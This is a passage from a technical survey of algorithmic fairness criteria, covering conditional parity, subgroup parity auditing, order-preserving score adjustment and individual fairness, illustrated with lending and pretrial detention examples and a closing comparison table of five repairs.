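Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of factors to the law or to experts in the field. They doubt, for example, that being a "husband" or "wife" could explain a difference between the sexes, because the words reveal sex. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) cites a proposal that courts should decide case by case. Žliobaitė and colleagues also assume that past decision-makers discriminated directly and did not use proxies. If local banks refused to open accounts for members of group b,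 length of credit history may be an accurate predictor and still put them at a disadvantage because of that refusal.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) raises a different objection, that conditional parity forces the decision-maker to ignore group membership. The objection holds if L includes every other feature the decision-maker uses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, with a shorter list, the most useful rule generally has a separate threshold for each combination of group and legitimate factor.

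They also estimated the loss in crime prevention, using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants before trial and prevent as much violent crime as possible. The only legitimate factor was the number of previous convictions, grouped into four bands.

| Constraint on detention rates | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
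|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Conditional parity | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means the best unconstrained rule would have released the person. That rule would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White ones. Conditional parity leads to smaller losses partly because it allows any difference in detention rates that previous convictions explain. The outcome is a new arrest for violence, so bias in policing could affect both the estimated risks and the estimated losses.

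Corbett-Davies and colleagues used bands because the data were too sparse to compare defendants at every exact number of convictions. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines the criterion only for values of L that occur in both groups. The criterion therefore does not restrict how a bank treats applicants whose qualification nobody in the other group has.

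### Subgroup parity

Conditional parity compares people who share a qualification. Subgroup parity keeps the plain comparison of selection rates but applies it to many overlapping groups at once. Kearns and colleagues proposed it against fairness gerrymandering, in which a classifier satisfies parity for race and for sex but mistreats a combination of the two. A classifier satisfies their criterion if, for every subgroup g in a chosen family,

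(share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ.

In their example, a classifier accepts only Black men and White women. Black women make up a quarter of the population, and their selection rate is 0% compared with 50% overall, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The classifier would therefore violate a limit of γ = 0.01.

The same limit would let a bank with an overall selection rate of 50% refuse everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants. It would also allow the HIV example from *Fairness Through Awareness*, in which an advertiser reaches 10% of the population, including everyone with AIDS. People with AIDS are 0.1% of the population, so the left side is only 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009.

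Kearns and colleagues deliberately discount small subgroups because a small sample gives little evidence of a selection rate. Suppose an auditor checks all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes, with ten people in each, and the bank decides every case by tossing a coin. About 56 of the subgroups would have two or fewer acceptances by chance. More data would help, but a small, mistreated group may never provide enough.

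### Finding the mistreated subgroup

Checking every subgroup separately soon becomes impractical, so Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor tries to predict the bank's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example with race and sex, the rule "accepted if a Black man, otherwise refused" is right for 75% of people, whereas guessing would be right for 50%. From this difference, the auditor can tell that Black men have an unusual selection rate.

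The two problems are equivalent up to a factor of two. When the overall selection rate is one half, a violation of size γ means that membership in some subgroup, or in its complement, predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least ½ + γ. Conversely, a subgroup whose membership predicts them with that accuracy implies a violation of at least γ/2. The auditor needs the decisions and protected attributes but not the bank's other features, which may be trade secrets.

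Because of this equivalence, no efficient audit works on every dataset. Computer scientists already knew that the auditor's prediction problem, called weak agnostic learning, is hard even for simple families of subgroups, such as those defined by a list of required attributes or by a weighted sum of attributes. An auditor can still use an ordinary method such as logistic regression, but if it finds no mistreated subgroup, one may still exist.

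To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor.

1. The Learner trains a classifier that minimises errors plus any penalties the Auditor has imposed so far.
2. The Auditor takes the average of all the classifiers to date and looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for it.
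3. After many rounds, the bank keeps the whole collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision.

They prove that one version comes close to the best fair mixture of classifiers in a polynomial number of rounds, if both players can solve their prediction problems. The number of rounds can still be very large. It grows with the fourth power of the precision, so reducing the error margin to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

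In their experiment, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler version that is certain to converge only in the limit. The task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, and 18 attributes describing race and related characteristics defined the subgroups. Predicting "low" every time gives an error of 30%. The trained mixtures ranged from an error of 21%, where the Auditor's regression found no unfairness, to an error of 12% with an unfairness of 0.025. These figures come from the training data and are for equal false-positive rates, although the method also works for parity.

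Looking only at the worst subgroup can also hide how widespread a problem is. Selection rates of 60%, 50%, 50% and 40% have the same largest gap as rates of 60%, 60%, 40% and 40%. Sheng and colleagues propose measures that use all the rates, including the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0.075 for the first set and 0.1 for the second.

Subgroup parity does not answer the main objection to parity. A bank could choose the least reliable borrowers within every subgroup of group b and still match all the selection rates. Adding F to the attributes that define subgroups would not help, because the bank would then have to select people with and without F at equal rates and could not use F at all.

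### Order-preserving adjustment

A bank can prevent that choice by keeping each group's applicants in order of their scores. Order-preserving adjustment does this while giving both groups the same distribution of scores. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently derived the formula

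new score = Σ_s′ π_s′ Q_s′(F_s(r)).

Here r is the original score of a person in group s, and F_s(r) is the share of that group with a score of r or less. Q_s′ gives the score at the same rank in group s′, and π_s′ is that group's share of the population. The formula finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the scores at that rank in every group, and averages them.

Suppose there are five applicants in each group.

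| Rank within group | Group a | Group b | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, four people in group a and two in group b get loans under the original scores. Under the new scores, three people in each group get loans. The fourth person in group a loses a loan and the third in group b gains one. The selection rates would also match at any other threshold, so the adjustment satisfies the stronger form of parity.

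Both papers prove that no other scores with this property are closer to the best possible predictions, as measured by average squared error. Le Gouic and colleagues also show that this error increases by exactly the average squared distance that the scores move. If the original scores in the table are the true probabilities of repayment, the increase is 0.0185.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, count changed decisions instead. They prove that, for a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, the expected share of changed decisions equals the average distance the scores move. In the table, moving both groups halfway changes 13% of decisions. Raising group b to group a's original scores also changes 13%, but nobody in group a loses a loan. If one group is larger, the fewest decisions change when the smaller group takes on the larger group's scores.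 The choice of measure can therefore affect how the favoured group is treated.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds that existing methods for tabular data often help the disadvantaged group but significantly harm the other. When a leading method was applied to the disadvantaged group alone, the favoured group had higher selection and true-positive rates than when it was applied to both, and the disadvantaged group did about as well.

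A bank can apply the formula to any existing model. The bank needs past applicants' features and groups but not their outcomes, so it can include refused applicants if it kept their forms. For two groups of different sizes, Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest parity gap at any threshold is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people sampled from the smaller group. This worst-case limit is about 6 percentage points when N is 10,000, but about 60 when N is 100, which is too weak to be useful.

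*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) allows the groups' scores to differ by up to a chosen amount. With two groups, the best solution depends on how the bank measures that difference. For the five pairs in the table, a limit on the average difference subtracts the same amount from each pair's gap, without taking any gap below zero. A limit on the root-mean-square difference shrinks every gap by the same proportion. A limit of 0.25 on the largest difference would reduce only the gaps of 0.3 and 0.4.

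### What a correct order prevents

The self-fulfilling prophecy arises only if a bank passes over good borrowers in group b for worse ones. With adjusted scores and one threshold, the bank must accept everyone in the group who ranks above the last person selected. In the lending example, 20 loans in group b would go to the 20 people with F, and 18 of them would repay.

This protection depends on the accuracy of the original ranking. If the ranking of group b in the five-person example is the reverse of its members' true chances of repayment, the adjustment selects that group's three worst borrowers. Similarly, in the recruitment example, talented members of group b study engineering, so a score that rewards economics puts them at the bottom of their group, and the adjustment keeps them there.

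A hostile bank could also spoil the ranking on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a decision-maker can discriminate with perfectly calibrated scores by ignoring information about one group. In the lending example, the bank could give everyone in group b the same score of 0.34. This is calibrated, because 34% of the group would repay, but it leaves no ranking within the group for the adjustment to preserve. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a small random number to each score, so the bank would choose borrowers in group b at random.

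### Parity and individual fairness together

An adjustment that preserves order can still change the distances between scores, which individual fairness depends on. In the five-person example, the third person in group a and the first in group b both start with 0.7, but their new scores are 0.55 and 0.8. Within group a, the distance between the third and fourth people also grows, from 0.1 to 0.15. If the similarity metric is the difference in original scores, the new scores break the Lipschitz condition.

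*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment on the Adult dataset with the disparate impact remover, another repair that aims at parity between groups. The repair reduced individual fairness more when the groups started further apart. It was also more likely to reduce individual fairness when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed only in spread.

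Parity and individual fairness cannot always be satisfied together. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) looks for a randomised classifier for each group that satisfies both, but the problem may have no solution if parity must be exact. The remedy is again to allow a limited parity gap.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes to remove the conflict between parity and individual fairness by transforming the data to resemble a hypothetical world in which the protected attribute has no unfair effects. The two agree there because the method assumes that the groups would be equal. Like the adjusted metrics that Binns discusses, the method relies on a moral and causal assumption that the data cannot confirm.

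In the lending example, order-preserving adjustment with a threshold of 0.5 produces the same decisions as fair affirmative action, so people without F again have a better chance in group b than in group a. Conditional parity on F would forbid this. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) combines conditional parity with order-preserving adjustment. It brings the groups' scores together within each value of a further variable. If that variable were F, the adjustment would leave the original rule unchanged.

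### The five repairs and missing data

Missing feature values affect each repair differently. A bank that refuses every applicant whose credit-history field is blank satisfies conditional parity if a blank counts as a legitimate reason for refusal.

With order-preserving adjustment, blanks cannot cause a parity gap, but the value used to fill them can affect who gets a loan. In the earlier income example, 50 of the 100 people in group b left the box blank, and 10 stated an income of 45,000. Suppose the bank ranks people by income and lends to the top half of each group. If it fills the blanks with 30,000, all 10 get loans. If it fills them with 46,500, the people who left the box blank rank above those 10, and none of the 10 gets a loan.

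Missing records of refused applicants can do less harm under conditional parity. When the bank's data left out people without F, the measured parity gap changed from 40 points to zero or −40. Comparing only people with F would have given the correct rates each time, 100% in both groups. This works only if F was the sole reason for the past refusals.

All five repairs need data on group membership at some stage. Jiang and colleagues offer a version of their method that uses this data only in training, but a bank that has never recorded it cannot train that version either. The table covers the three cases from *Fairness Through Awareness*: reduced utility, in which an organisation overlooks talent by using the wrong criterion for one group; the self-fulfilling prophecy; and subset targeting, in which a seller singles out part of a group.

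| Repair | Prevents reduced utility? | Prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy? | Prevents subset targeting? | Group labels needed | If feature values are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair affirmative action | Only if the metric matches talented people across groups | Yes, if the metric reflects ability to repay | Partly, because similar members get similar treatment | For matching and for each decision | The metric needs a distance for blanks |
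| Learned fair representations | Possibly, if the training data show what predicts success in each group | Only if the vendor cannot recover the group | Only if the representation hides the subset | In training, and in use if feature weights differ by group | Blanks need imputation or an indicator |
| Conditional parity | Only if the legitimate factor reflects talent | Only if the factor reflects ability to repay | Only if the factor separates the subset from the rest | Together with the legitimate factor | The factor must be known, or blanks treated as a separate value |
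| Subgroup parity | No | No | Yes, if protected attributes define the subset and it is large enough | Every protected attribute that defines a subgroup | The audit is unaffected, but the classifier still has to handle blanks |
| Order-preserving adjustment | Only if the score ranks each group correctly | Yes, if the score ranks each group correctly | Only if the score does not single out the subset | For each decision, except in the version that uses them only in training | Imputation can change a person's rank |
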